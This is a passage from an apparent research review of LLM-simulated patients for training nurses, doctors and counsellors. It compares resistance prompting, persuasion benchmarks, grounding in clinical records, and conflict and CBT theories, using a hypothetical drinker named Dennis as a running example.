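A designer who finds simulated patients too agreeable may simply label them resistant. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) reproduces a prompt from the simulator AnnaAgent that includes the line "You harbor resistance toward the counselor and are reluctant to accept help." The prompt also includes an instruction to express dissatisfaction with unhelpful replies, but it doesn't describe what would lower the resistance. At worst, a patient like Dennis prompted this way answers "I don't need help" to both "That sounds like a rough week" and "Face it, you're an alcoholic."

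A finer scale doesn't necessarily solve this. *ODRA* (2026) gives the model an exact resistance level between 0 and 10. One sample reply at level 7.4 is "That they didn't want to talk to me." One at 6.2 is "That it meant something was wrong with me." Both look like direct answers to a therapist's question, and the second is, if anything, more revealing. The number sets how much the patient should resist, but not which topic they guard or how they resist.

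Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive-VP*, tested directly whether patients seem more realistic when they react to how people treat them. Their simulator trains South Korean nurses to deal with difficult hospital patients, whom Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays. It scores the nurse's communication from 0 to 5:

- 1 point for a calm and clear tone
- 1 point for sufficient empathy
- 1 point each for offering the patient a choice, setting limits and solving the problem together, if the nurse has done so at least once in the conversation
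- minus 1 point for a dismissive command, for denying the patient's beliefs or for claiming empathy too early

Three LLM evaluators, in the roles of a nursing professor, a communication trainer and a clinical psychologist, have to agree on each point. A low score makes the patient more hostile or uncooperative, and a high score calms the patient down, within limits that fit the character. Another module checks each reply for excessive hostility before the nurse sees it.

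In the main experiment, 28 nurses with at least three years of experience each talked to eight patients. Half of the nurses got the adaptive version, and the other half got static patients with the same profiles but without the scoring and adjustment. The nurses rated the adaptive patients significantly higher for conversational realism (p = 0.008) and for staying in their role (p = 0.043). One nurse complained that a static patient would not calm down however well she responded. Another said, "If the patient never calms down, it might discourage novice nurses."

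Nurses rated the static patients lower for staying in role, even though these patients were, if anything, more uniform. In a sample conversation, the static patient keeps up the same confrontational tone even when the nurse responds well. Nurses apparently did not see this as true to character. A person with a temper still reacts to what others do, so a measure of consistency that rewards an unchanging tone would rank the two versions in the wrong order.

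The experiment probably gives more evidence about how patients calm down than about how they get angrier, since experienced nurses make fewer of the mistakes that should provoke a patient. The scoring rule may also be too lenient. Points for offering choices, setting limits and solving problems appear to last for the rest of the conversation, so a nurse who has earned all three could then turn dismissive and still score 2. Lee and colleagues measured how realistic the patients seemed but did not test whether nurses learned more from them.

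The static patients stayed hostile, while Kim and colleagues' clients opened up despite instructions to be closed. This may be because hostility is easier to perform than guardedness. A model can express anger in every line, but to be guarded it has to withhold information in its prompt, and models tend to use what they are given.

### Stubborn patients or weak persuaders?

Models tend to play agreeable patients, yet other models sometimes can't persuade them. In *ChatCLIDS* (Yao, Chafekar and colleagues, 2025), 13 models played a nurse who recommends an automated insulin system to patients with type 1 diabetes, all played by GPT-4o. Clinicians reviewed the patients' profiles, which combine details from online diabetes forums with reasons for not wanting the device, such as cost, distrust or a bad experience. The researchers classed patients as easy, medium or hard based on the number and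 severity of these reasons and the patients' background.

After each exchange, the patient model rated from 1 to 10 how far the nurse had persuaded it. The score for a visit compares the first rating, R₀, with the last, R:

score = (R − R₀)/(10 − R₀) if the rating rose or stayed the same, and (R − R₀)/(R₀ − 1) if it fell

A score of 1 means complete persuasion, and −1 means that the rating fell to the minimum. In visits of up to 24 turns, the 13 nurse models scored from 0.37 to 0.94 with easy patients and from −0.57 to −0.03 with hard ones. Most models did better when they explicitly chose a persuasive strategy before each reply, but the best score with hard patients was still only 0.03.

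The negative scores may be less bad than they look. A patient who rises from 3 to 4 scores 1/7, or 0.14, while one who falls from 3 to 2 scores −1/2. Their scores average −0.18, although their average rating is still 3. If hard patients tend to start low, the formula weights their losses more heavily than their gains.

Yao and colleagues also ran ten visits in a row, with and without a sceptical acquaintance who spread doubt and misinformation between visits. Hard patients rarely got above an average rating of 6. The researchers report that the sceptic lowered every model's score, but in their table GPT-4o's score rose from 17.8 to 21.3 and GPT-4.1's from 16.4 to 25.1. The score for repeated visits may therefore not accurately measure how persuasive a model is.

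The paper concludes that current models are not robust enough to change health behaviour. But the patient is also a model, and it rates for itself how far it was persuaded. The hard patients' prompts contain more and stronger reasons to refuse, so their refusals may show mainly that GPT-4o followed its instructions. Several nurse models persuaded the easy patients almost completely in one visit, which looks like over-cooperation because those patients also had reasons to hesitate. The difficulty levels can rank the patients correctly without matching how hard real patients are to persuade in a clinic.

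Two clinical experts found 90% of the sampled changes in rating justified and 92.5% of the simulated patients' behaviour realistic. The patients also responded to what the nurse did: when o4-mini played the nurse, building rapport and making small requests were more often followed by small gains. Stubbornness is realistic too, since fewer than a quarter of real eligible patients start using such a system. A nurse who keeps pressing a reluctant patient with arguments may make things worse, as motivational interviewing would predict, and a falling rating would then be the right response.

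The results are more reliable for comparing persuaders, because GPT-4o played the patients for every model. But a model may do well because its style suits GPT-4o, and GPT-4o itself had the best average when the nurse chose strategies explicitly.

Handling a refusal acceptably is also easier than changing someone's mind. *Beyond Idealized Patients* (Li, Jie and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as doctors on real and role-played consultations, including 261 in which the patient refused or questioned the recommended care. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, gave in without addressing the refusal 21 times, but no other model did so more than twice. The study judged only the doctor's reply, so a simulated patient's stubbornness could not affect the result.

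Both the simulated patients and the models trying to persuade them may have contributed to the failure in *ChatCLIDS*. Measuring each one's share would require experienced diabetes nurses to counsel the same patients through whole visits. Yao and colleagues had experts write their own replies in 25 cases, but only one reply per case. The models would be weak persuaders if the nurses succeeded with the hard patients, and the patients would be too stubborn if the nurses failed with those they would expect to persuade in their own clinics.

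## Grounding in clinical records and real conversations

Most simulated patients start from a persona that a researcher or another model invented. Grounding in clinical data replaces some or all of that persona with material from real patients, such as hospital records or counselling transcripts.

The argument for records has four steps:

1. A record settles facts before the conversation starts. Suppose Dennis's doctor noted that he takes a tablet for high blood pressure and that his father drank heavily.
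2. Once the facts are settled, an answer about them is right or wrong.
3. A person or a program can therefore compare each reply with the record. "My dad never touched a drop" contradicts it, and "I'm on insulin" has no basis in it.
4. The designer can count these errors, or have the software replace the reply before the counsellor sees it.

The last three steps would work just as well with a detailed made-up record. But the facts in a real record occurred together in one person, so the designer doesn't have to guess which symptoms, habits and circumstances go together.

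None of the steps concerns how Dennis talks or when he opens up, and a record usually contains little about either. Clinicians write records for other clinicians, so his would contain "hypertension" rather than "my blood pressure thing", and would seldom mention that he answered in single words. Dennis may also have hidden from his doctor what he would hide from a counsellor. If he told the doctor that he has "a couple at the weekend", that understatement is recorded as fact, and a program that checked his replies against the record would reject the real figure as an invention.

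### From a hospital visit to a patient description

Rashidian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents for Conversational Patient Triage*, are the source that Steenstra and colleagues cite for grounding in clinical data. They needed patients for testing an AI system that does triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. They made the patients as follows:

1. They obtained 21,779 de-identified records of 1,000 people. GPT-4o-mini sorted the visits by type, and the researchers kept first visits for a new problem.
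2. The same model sorted these visits by symptom. The researchers dropped the psychological ones, because mental health assessment needs its own screening tools and crisis procedures.
3. They chose 44 to 68 visits from each of the nine remaining groups, 519 in total.
4. They turned each visit into a vignette, a description of the patient and the symptoms, and put it in the prompt.

The prompt tells the model to use everyday words, to offer one or two symptoms at a time, and to mention their severity or duration only when asked. If the vignette doesn't contain an answer, the model should use common sense, which means denying any symptom the vignette doesn't mention.

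Two clinicians with about 50 years of combined experience reviewed the conversations between these patients and the triage system. Only one of their 14 questions was about the patient, and it was whether the patient's answers were consistent with each other and with the vignette. Both clinicians found the answers consistent in 97.7% of cases.

That is good evidence that a model can stick to a page of medical facts during a triage interview, but weak evidence that the record made the difference, because the study had no comparison with invented vignettes. The clinicians also compared the conversations only with the vignettes, not with anything the real patients had said. If Dennis's doctor never asked about his sleep, the simulated Dennis would say he sleeps fine, and a reviewer would find no contradiction. The study also offers little support for simulated therapy patients, since it left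 out psychological complaints and its patients had no obvious reason to resist.

The record of a hospital visit may also contain too much, such as a diagnosis or scan result that the patient could not have known on arrival. *ELICITED* (2026), a test for triage systems, therefore separates what is visible at the start, what the patient can reveal if asked, and what becomes available only later. It also logs each fact the patient discloses, with the matching entry in the record and the turn in which the patient disclosed it. A similar log would be useful in counselling simulations, because it would show whether Dennis mentioned the argument with his wife in his first answer or after twenty minutes of questions.

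### Facts from the hospital, manner from the literature

Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *PATIENTSIM*, built 170 patient profiles from the records of a Boston hospital's emergency department. Each patient had one of five conditions, including pneumonia, heart attack and stroke. The researchers kept facts and manner apart, so it is possible to trace where each part of a patient comes from:

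| Part of the patient | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, pain score, medication, diagnosis | Tables in the hospital's database |
| Symptoms, allergies, medical and family history | Discharge notes, from which a language model extracted them |
| Exercise, smoking, drinking, living situation and occupation, where the notes lack them | A language model's guess from the rest of the profile |
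| Personality, command of English, memory, confusion | Published research and advice from medical experts |

The personas in the last row vary along four axes. A patient can be neutral, impatient, overanxious, distrustful, overly positive or verbose, can have one of three levels of English, and can remember their medical history well or badly, which makes 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations. The fourth axis is confusion, and it adds only one combination, for a total of 37, because the other three traits are fixed for a highly confused patient. The researchers combined these personas with the profiles at random, so a distrustful simulated patient may have the symptoms of a real patient who trusted their doctors.

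They let a model guess the missing habits because habits make a patient more realistic and usually don't affect the important outcomes. That is reasonable for a patient with a blocked intestine, but for Dennis, a model could invent how much he drinks, which is the main fact of his case.

Eight models played the patients, with GPT-4o mini as the doctor and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. When a patient's sentence concerned something in the profile, it contradicted the profile 2% to 6% of the time. But 32% to 49% of the informative sentences included at least one detail that was not in the profile. Four clinicians rated the plausibility of such details from Llama 3.3 70B at 3.91 out of 4. Plausible details keep a conversation going, but even with a 24-item profile, nobody can check whether these additions are true of the original patient.

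The patients' manner depended heavily on which model played them. All eight models scored a perfect 4 for neutral patients. For distrustful patients, three models scored 4 and the other five scored between 1.71 and 2.76. Qwen2.5-72B had the lowest score, but it contradicted the profile in fewer than 5% of the relevant sentences. So a model can get the medical history right and still fail to play someone who doubts the doctor. Kyung and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models less likely to express negative emotions.

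The final simulator used Llama 3.3 70B, and the same four clinicians held 108 conversations with it, each lasting 10 to 15 minutes. The average rating was 3.89 out of 4, but the clinicians' comments were more mixed. One comment was that an impatient simulated patient resembled a real patient from the day before so closely that it was upsetting. Another was that some simulated patients were so irritable that real patients would have walked out.

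The patients' personalities also seemed to affect what a doctor could learn from them. The clinicians' suggested diagnoses included the right one for 83% of neutral patients but only 69% of overly positive ones, who tend to play down their symptoms. When GPT-4o mini was the doctor, the figures were 71% and 38%. Each personality was given to a different set of patients, so some of the gap may come from harder cases. Even so, the gap suggests that traits not drawn from a patient's record can greatly affect test results.

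Real patients are also vaguer than their records. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) modified the simulator so that patients described their symptoms less specifically, and asked three physicians to compare single replies from the two versions in 41 conversations. The physicians preferred the vaguer reply in 46% of cases and the original in 24%, and considered the rest comparable. However, they hardly agreed with each other (the agreement coefficient was 0.06, where 0 is chance).

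### Looking up each answer

In *AIPatient*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) stored facts about patients outside the prompt, rather than in a long profile that the model would have to search every time it replied. They used a language model to extract symptoms, medical history and family history from the records of 1,495 hospital patients, and put them in a knowledge graph, a database in which labelled links connect the facts. In one example, a link connects the patient to "both parents" and another connects the parents to "stroke".

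When a student asks a question, the software goes through these steps:

1. One agent (a language model with a single task) selects the relevant part of the graph, while another restates the question in more general terms.
2. A third agent writes a database query, which retrieves the facts.
3. A checker decides whether the facts answer the question. If they don't, it rephrases the question and the search starts again. After three failures, the patient answers "I don't know."
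4. Another agent puts the facts into everyday language to suit an assigned personality.

With this method, 94% of the answers to 524 questions about 56 patients were correct. The questions were like "What is the duration of the symptom 'chest pain'?", so the test measured how well the system finds facts, not whether it stays in character. Looking up each fact afresh should prevent drift, because the database doesn't change during the conversation. The personality lacks this protection because it exists only as an instruction to the rewriting agent.

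The database also shows how little a hospital record contains about a patient's experience. Of 11,013 symptoms, only 176 had a recorded duration, 472 a frequency and 630 an intensity. Duration is among the first things a doctor asks about, yet it was missing for more than 98% of these symptoms.

Yu and colleagues have the patient say "I don't know" in such cases, while Rashidian and colleagues rely on common sense and Kyung and colleagues let the model invent something plausible. Each choice has a drawback in counselling practice. An invented answer may be wrong, and a standard denial may hide a problem. Resistant patients often say "I don't know", so a student who hears it from Dennis may start working on his reluctance when the answer is only missing from the database.

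### What happens when a model plays the raw record

*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* tests how well a language model can simulate a patient from a psychiatric record alone. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Terra play the patients in 30 cases from de-identified records, with two versions of each patient. The prompt for the first version contained the original case and an instruction to play the patient.

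For the second version, a model rewrote the case as a life story, with randomly chosen personality traits and a list of facts. Each fact had a disclosure level, which set whether the patient should volunteer it, mention it when the subject came up, give it only if asked directly, or withhold it at first. Dennis might volunteer his job, admit to poor sleep if asked, and keep quiet about the argument with his wife.

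Two psychology experts interviewed the patients for up to 16 exchanges without knowing which version they had. Each expert saw every case once.

| Experts' assessment | Raw case | Profile with disclosure levels |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed too much | 11 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Expressed themselves artificially | 12 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Stated unsupported clinical facts | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Overall authenticity (1–5) | 3.47 | 4.50 |

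The simulated patients given the raw case seldom invented clinical facts, but more than a third of them said too much. A real record therefore doesn't prevent over-cooperation, and may even encourage it by giving the model a full list of things to reveal.

The second version did much better, but it differed from the first in several ways, so the disclosure levels may not explain all of the improvement. A model, not the patients, set those levels by deciding what each person would be reluctant to discuss.

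The experts' first diagnosis matched the intended one for 29 of the patients with profiles and 24 of those with the raw case. The researchers take this as a sign that the profiles fit the diagnosis better. But the model that wrote the profiles knew the diagnosis and its official criteria, so it may have made the patients more typical than the people in the records.

### Reluctance without false facts

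Simulated patients are more realistic when they forget or conceal things, but a model told to be forgetful may also start making things up. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) is designed to add this realism without the fabrication. Its simulator has six communication problems, each with a severity from 0 to 4: poor memory, limited health knowledge, strong emotion, rambling, reluctance because of stigma, and fixed ideas from the internet. At level 3 of the stigma setting, the patient at first denies things such as drinking and admits to them only after empathetic questions, and at level 4 the patient may lie.

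The simulator produces each reply in three steps:

1. A model writes a reply based on the record, the conversation so far and the assigned problems. It doesn't know the diagnosis.
2. A verifier splits the reply into separate medical claims and checks each one against the record. It uses a large medical vocabulary to match everyday words with clinical terms, so "blood pressure pill" passes if the record lists metoprolol. If the patient leaves out a symptom, the verifier checks whether the assigned problems explain the omission.
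3. If a claim fails, the model tries again with an explanation of the mistake. After two failed attempts, the patient gives an evasive answer with no medical content.

Suppose the counsellor asks Dennis whether he drinks, and the model writes, "Not really. It's the diabetes that makes me tired." The software allows the denial, because Dennis is supposed to be ashamed of his drinking, but rejects the mention of diabetes, because he doesn't have it. A simple comparison with the record could not distinguish the patient's concealment from the model's mistake.

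The researchers compared the full system with two simpler ones:

| Version | Hallucination rate | Free of all checked errors | Realism (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 24.2% | 67.5% | 4.18 |
| Verifier with a prompt only | 17.8% | 79.8% | 4.11 |
| Verifier with the medical vocabulary | 6.7% | 93.3% | 4.05 |

Hallucination here means medical content that the record doesn't support. Mansouri and colleagues describe the rate as a share of replies in one place and of conversations in another, so the absolute level is uncertain, but the order of the three versions is clear. The experiment tested the effect of the verifier, not the effect of the record. The rate was high without a verifier, so a model can still make things up when the patient's record is in its prompt.

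Some of the 300 cases came from an artificial dataset and others from emergency department records. The verifier checks both in the same way, which supports the idea that much of the benefit comes from having fixed facts, whether or not they describe a real person.

The verifier would be less useful to a counsellor because it ignores anything non-medical, such as expressions of emotion. It would catch an invented illness but probably miss an invented quarrel. The patient's reluctance is also a fixed setting. Mansouri and colleagues leave severity that changes as rapport develops to future work, so for now only the wording of the prompt makes a patient open up. In their design, an emotional patient becomes more distressed as the interview goes on. They regard this as realistic, but it is drift if nothing the doctor does explains it.

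### Patients assembled from many records

Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing AI Trustworthiness Through Patient Simulation*, come closer to mental health. They tested an AI system that asks people with depression about their history and recommends an antidepressant. Their data came from 58,446 people with major depression in All of Us, a large American research programme. They didn't copy any of these people. They assembled each patient from separate traits, using the risk ratio

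RR(s, v) = P(response | s and v) / P(response | s)

Here s is a trait the patient already has, v is a candidate for the next trait, and "response" means an antidepressant worked. Suppose the drug worked for 40% of people with an anxiety disorder and 50% of those who also had insomnia. The ratio is 0.50/0.40 = 1.25.

The program starts with an age and a gender. It then goes through the 500 traits that best predict response and adds each one whose ratio with every trait already chosen is between 0.67 and 7. Finally, it adds a few traits from outside the 500 that have a ratio above 1.5 with at least one trait already chosen. The finished patients had about 8 traits each, compared with 99 in a typical record.

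The researchers say that this selects traits that are independent of each other and make clinical sense together, but the formula doesn't ensure either. They define a ratio above 1.5 as a positive association, yet the average ratio in the finished patients was 2.64. The upper limit of 7 excludes very little. For example, if a drug works for 40% of people with the first trait, the ratio can't exceed 1/0.40 = 2.5. The ratio also measures how a second trait changes the chance that the drug works, not how often the two traits occur in the same person. So these patients lack the main advantage of a real record, which is that somebody had that combination of traits.

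The simulated patients' manner again has a different source from their medical facts. Shawon and colleagues drew on earlier research to write five ways of speaking, including one for depression with short, resigned answers, and three ways of behaving (cooperative, distracted and combative). The patient model has to mark every medical fact with its number in the profile, so that it is easy to trace. The software removes these numbers before the decision aid receives the reply.

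Across 500 conversations, an LLM judge found that 96.6% of 8,210 medical statements were accurate. A more difficult patient isn't necessarily less accurate, and rambling seems more likely than hostility to produce unsupported statements. The distracted patients' statements had no basis in the profile 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the combative patients and 0.4% for the cooperative ones. Shawon and colleagues suggest that combative patients make few mistakes because they say little beyond what was asked. Human annotators found that the unsupported statements were mostly harmless mentions of painkillers, vitamins or headaches.

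They also tested how well people can detect wrong facts by secretly replacing some facts with similar but incorrect ones, such as "hypertension" with "prehypertension". The two annotators, one with a psychology degree and one a nurse practitioner, agreed well across all the facts they rated (a kappa of 0.73) but poorly on the replaced ones (0.30). A record makes it possible to detect errors, but a trained reader can still miss small ones.

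### Learning from real conversations

Transcripts contain much of what clinical records leave out, such as how long a patient's answers are, which words the patient uses, what they avoid and how they react to a particular remark. A designer can put examples or statistics from transcripts into the prompt or the software, or train the model on the patients' lines.

Yang and colleagues used counselling sessions to estimate how often clients with a given attitude deny, blame or hesitate. A designer could also use real sessions as a target, by comparing the share of a simulated patient's messages that are resistant with the share that Li, Chen and colleagues found in Chinese text counselling.

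Eeyore (2025) takes the second route, using dialogues about depression and feedback from experts to train a model to play patients with depression. This kind of training could plausibly correct simulated patients who explain their feelings too clearly, because real speakers are often vague and the model learns to talk as they do. With prompting, the vagueness has to be described, which is harder. The expert feedback matters because a model trained to imitate data also copies its flaws, as probably happened when Abdulhai and colleagues fine-tuned their simulated patient.

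Training on many speakers can teach a model how people with depression tend to talk, but the model still needs a persona to play Dennis in particular. Over a long session, it could drift from Dennis towards the average speaker in its training data while still sounding authentic. To detect this, a rater would have to compare the later replies with the persona, because asking only whether they sound like a real patient would miss the drift.

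A transcript also shows only one path through a conversation. If a client opened up after a sympathetic remark, nobody knows how the same client would have responded to a lecture. With enough transcripts, a model can learn from other clients who were lectured, but only if the collection includes bad counselling. The acted demonstrations that Yang and colleagues used contain little of it. Recordings of beginners with real clients would provide more, but confidentiality makes them harder to collect and share.

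*Synthetic or Authentic?* (2026) builds its simulated patients from longitudinal evidence, meaning evidence about the same person at several points in time. This could help show how a particular person's symptoms and way of talking vary from month to month, which a single hospital visit or session can't. Without this information, a designer who sees a simulated patient change can't easily tell normal fluctuation from a fault in the model.

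Other researchers have based personas on published case vignettes or on survey data about drinking. Like a clinical record, a survey answer states a fact about a person but doesn't show how that person would tell a counsellor about it.

### The missing comparison

The case for clinical data is strongest for factual errors, though even there the best evidence concerns a program that checks each reply against the record. For over-cooperation, the evidence points the other way. Simulated patients given only a raw psychiatric record said too much in 11 of 30 interviews, and the improvement came with a profile that included rules on disclosure. Such rules can be sensible, but none of the record-based simulators used rules drawn from observing what the real patient withheld.

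It is not yet known whether grounding a patient in data reduces drift. None of the experiments on records described here compares a grounded patient with an ungrounded one over many turns. Rashidian and colleagues had no comparison group, and Kyung and colleagues compared models that all had the same kind of profile. Mansouri and colleagues varied the checking, and the physicians in *Think Like a Doctor* compared single replies. The interviews with raw cases and profiles lasted up to 16 exchanges, but both versions were based on the same record. The experts also gave each interview only one set of ratings, which can't show whether a patient became less guarded during the interview.

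A fair experiment would compare a patient built from a real clinical record with one built from an invented record of the same length and level of detail. Using Dennis's forty-word persona as the only comparison would not be enough, because a record is much longer. It takes up a larger share of the text and gives the model more to talk about, and either could slow drift even if every fact in the record were invented. The same model would play both patients with the same counsellors, and raters who didn't know which patient was which would separately score how well each kept to its facts and stayed guarded every few turns. If the two patients drifted equally fast, the designer could write a longer persona instead of obtaining hospital data.

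## Grounding in theories of conflict and therapy

Clinical data can give a simulated patient facts, such as Dennis's blood pressure tablets, or frequencies, such as how often clients like him deny a problem. A theory gives a rule for what kind of move comes next. According to one theory of conflict, people tend to answer a threat with a threat. Suppose the counsellor warns Dennis that she will ring his wife if he misses another appointment. A program that follows this theory would choose a threat as his next move, and the language model would only have to word it, perhaps as "Ring who you like, I'm not coming back."

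A theory can also cover clumsy counselling, which transcripts seldom contain. But the theory can be wrong, and it supplies no facts about Dennis, so the designer has to invent those or find them elsewhere.

### Interests, rights and power

The theory that Steenstra and colleagues give as their example, the Interests-Rights-Power framework, sorts what people say in a dispute by how they try to settle it:

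- Interests: the speaker talks about what either side wants, needs or fears. Dennis might say, "I just want to get home without another row."
- Rights: the speaker appeals to a rule, a contract or a standard of fairness. "You're not allowed to tell my wife what I say in here."
- Power: the speaker threatens or tries to force the other person. "Keep on like this and I'm walking out."

Appeals to rights or power tend to provoke more of the same, so a dispute can escalate, while talk about interests is more likely to end it. A later version of the framework has eight strategies, adding three cooperative ones (proposals, concessions and positive expectations) and two neutral ones (facts and remarks about procedure).

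Shaikh, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Rehearsal*, used the eight strategies in a program for practising arguments with a boss, a customer or a flatmate. It was not designed for therapy. GPT-4 plays the opponent and produces each reply in stages:

1. It classifies the user's message as one of the eight strategies.
2. It predicts which strategy the opponent would use next.
3. It writes a message that uses this strategy.
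4. It rates from 1 to 5 how far the conflict is calming down. The opponent starts at 1, and earlier ratings stay in the prompt so that its temper does not jump from one message to the next.

The second and third stages split one choice into two:

P(strategy, message | conversation) = P(strategy | conversation) × P(message | strategy, conversation)

With an ordinary prompt, the model writes the message directly, and its trained tendency to agree can affect every word. Once the program has set the strategy to power, a friendly message no longer fits. But the model also chooses the strategy, so it can still become cooperative too early.

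The researchers tested this by removing parts of the program. At 25 points in a set of conversations, four versions each wrote a reply. One of two researchers then ranked the replies by how well they would serve in an expert's role-play, without knowing which version wrote each one. The scores below are averages of 1 divided by the rank, so they can range from 0.25 for a version that always came last to 1 for one that always came first.

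| Version | First three messages | Last three messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Strategy only | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Rating only | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Strategy and rating | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The ordinary prompt did as well as the full program at the start, but by the end it came last almost every time, because its opponent gave in even when the user had offered nothing. The version with only strategies had the same fault. In the version with only ratings, the opponent stayed angry however well the user behaved.

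This is some of the best evidence that a theory helps a character hold out over a conversation, since the same model played every version and the gap between versions opened over time. But the test was small, and the two judges had developed the program and knew the framework it follows. Part of the benefit also has little to do with the theory. The ratings alone raised the late score from 0.29 to 0.57, and a designer could keep a running record of someone's temper without knowing about interests, rights and power.

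Shaikh and colleagues also tested whether practice on the program teaches anything. They recruited 40 people online, showed them all a four-minute video about the strategies and gave them a written summary. Half also practised on the program, with a limit of 25 minutes for the whole training. Everyone then argued by text message for ten turns with a researcher who did not know who had practised.

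| Average uses in the final argument | Video and summary | With practice as well |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Proposals | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Power | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Rights | 0.5 | about 0 |

All four differences were statistically significant. On a quiz about the strategies, the group that had practised scored 13.8 out of 20 and the other group scored 11.3, but this difference was not significant. So there is clearer evidence that practice changed people's behaviour than that it improved their knowledge of the strategies. It is unclear from this trial whether the theory made the practice useful, because the comparison group had no simulated opponent. Practising with an ordinary, over-agreeable GPT-4 might have taught them something too. The program also commented on each message and suggested better ones, which could account for much of the effect.

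The opponents' messages could make their strategy too obvious, a fault that also matters for simulated patients. When the program chose a rights strategy, the message often included "That's not fair!", and when it chose a proposal, the message might begin "I propose". People who appeal to fairness rarely say so this plainly, so a student who practised on such a patient could learn to listen for these stock phrases.

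A model can also choose a realistic mix of strategies and still get the tone wrong. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) had four models act out a dispute between a buyer and a seller over a sports shirt, 250 times each, and compared these with 248 disputes between people in the same roles. The models received a personality and a list of priorities but no instructions about strategy. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the strategy mixes of two human conversations differed by 0.127 on average. The average difference between a human conversation and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within 0.018 of that figure, while the other three models were off by 0.10 to 0.13.

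But Claude also expressed far more anger than the people did, and more than any other model. It almost never walked away from the negotiation, so its anger did not make it hard to deal with. The measure also doesn't account for the order of the moves, so a Dennis who threatens to leave after a kind remark and opens up after an insult could still have the same mix of moves as a human.

### A diagram of the patient's beliefs

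The conflict framework describes moves and leaves open why a person makes them. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on the links between a person's thoughts, feelings and actions, has a standard diagram for the reasons. Wang, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *Patient-Ψ*, used it to describe simulated patients. The diagram has eight parts, which for Dennis might contain the following:

| Part | Dennis |
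|---|---|
| Relevant history | His father drank and called him useless |
| Core belief | "I'm a failure" |
| Intermediate belief | "If I ask for help, people will see I can't cope" |
| Coping strategies | Works late, drinks, avoids serious talks |
| Situation | His wife asks how many he has had |
| Automatic thought | "I can't do anything right" |
| Emotions | Anger, shame |
| Behaviour | Takes his beer out to the garage |

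Two clinical psychologists wrote 106 such diagrams. They started from GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of therapy transcripts but invented new cases, so no diagram describes a real person. In the training program, a student talks to the patient, tries to fill in the diagram and then compares the attempt with the original.

GPT-4 plays the patient using the diagram and one of six conversational styles: plain, upset, verbose, reserved, tangential or pleasing. The researchers chose the styles after interviewing therapists and trainees. The pleasing patient agrees with everything, so over-cooperation is a trait of that character instead of a fault in all of them.

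Twenty mental health practitioners and 13 social work students compared *Patient-Ψ* with GPT-4 given only a general description of a patient with depression or anxiety. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour *Patient-Ψ*, the practitioners rated its similarity to real patients at 1.3. Its advantage was 1.3 for conversational style and 1.1 for emotional states, but only 0.6 for unhealthy patterns of thought, which the diagram describes most directly. One practitioner said that talking to the plain GPT-4 patient was "almost like doing therapy with a therapist".

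The comparison shows that a detailed persona with a style does better than a vague one, but not how much the theory contributes, because the plain patient also lacked a life story, a style and the instruction to reveal things slowly. Participants could probably also tell the two programs apart, since only one showed a diagram at the end.

The diagram explains why Dennis is ashamed but does not determine how he reacts when the counsellor lectures him. The style determines that, and it stays the same for the whole session, so an "upset" Dennis is as dismissive towards a counsellor who listens patiently as towards one who bullies him. The prompt also contains the complete diagram from the start, along with a request to reveal the deeper parts gradually. In a sample session that *PatientAct* reproduces, a *Patient-Ψ* client says by the fourth turn that she is "walking on eggshells" around her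 partner, and by the seventh she suggests her own solution.

### Memories with a trust threshold

*PatientAct* combines a theory of the person with rules for the next move. Its profiles follow the 5Ps, a scheme that clinicians use to summarise a case:

- Presenting problem: Dennis drinks every evening and his marriage is suffering.
- Precipitating factors, which explain why he has come now: he missed his son's match, and his wife made the appointment after the argument that followed.
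- Predisposing factors, which made him vulnerable: as a boy he hid upstairs when his father came home drunk, and he learned to keep quiet about it.
- Perpetuating factors, which keep the problem going: he drinks to fall asleep, sleeps badly, and is too tired the next evening to do anything but drink.
- Protective factors: he has a steady job and cares what his son thinks of him.

The profile also covers beliefs, triggers, coping habits and what the patient expects from other people, including the therapist. Dennis wants the counsellor to take him seriously, expects a lecture and makes jokes to avoid one. A language model writes all this from a short description of the case, and a second step checks for contradictions.

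The software then divides the profile in two. A basic part stays in the system prompt. GPT-5.4 breaks the rest into separate memories and gives each one a list of topics that bring it to mind, a threshold of trust from 1 to 4, and a mark if the topic would make the patient uncomfortable. Poor sleep gets a low threshold and a childhood humiliation a high one. Each time the therapist speaks, the simulator goes through these steps:

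1. The software finds the memories that are relevant to the therapist's message.
2. If the patient's trust has reached a memory's threshold, the software passes the memory to the model. If not, it holds the memory back, and for an uncomfortable topic it tells the model only that the therapist is near something sensitive.
3. The model chooses one of seven emotional reactions, such as understood, challenged or scared, and a level of intensity.
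4. It chooses one of eight behaviours, such as recounting events, exploring feelings or resisting. A strong reaction at low trust makes resistance likely. After two open replies in a row, the prompt tells the model that clients naturally pull back.
5. If the choice is resistance, the model picks one of seven forms based on Otani's categories, including minimal talk, hostility and agreement without engagement.
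6. The software adds these choices to the therapist's message, and the model writes the reply.
7. The model decides whether the exchange has changed the patient's trust.

Trust starts at 2.5 and by default stays the same. A slight change moves it up or down by 0.25, and a significant one by 0.5. An ordinary sympathetic remark or a sensible question does not change it. Trust rises when the therapist respects a change of subject, puts into words something the patient has not said, or sits through a silence. It falls when the therapist pushes, ignores resistance or sounds scripted.

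Suppose the memory of hiding from his father has a threshold of 3.5. Dennis's session might go like this:

| Exchange | What the counsellor does | Change | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about his shifts | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | Lets him change the subject when his father comes up | +0.25 | 2.75 |
| 3 | Remarks that he must be tired of being told off | +0.25 | 3.0 |
| 4 | "Was your father an alcoholic? I need an answer." | −0.5 | 2.5 |
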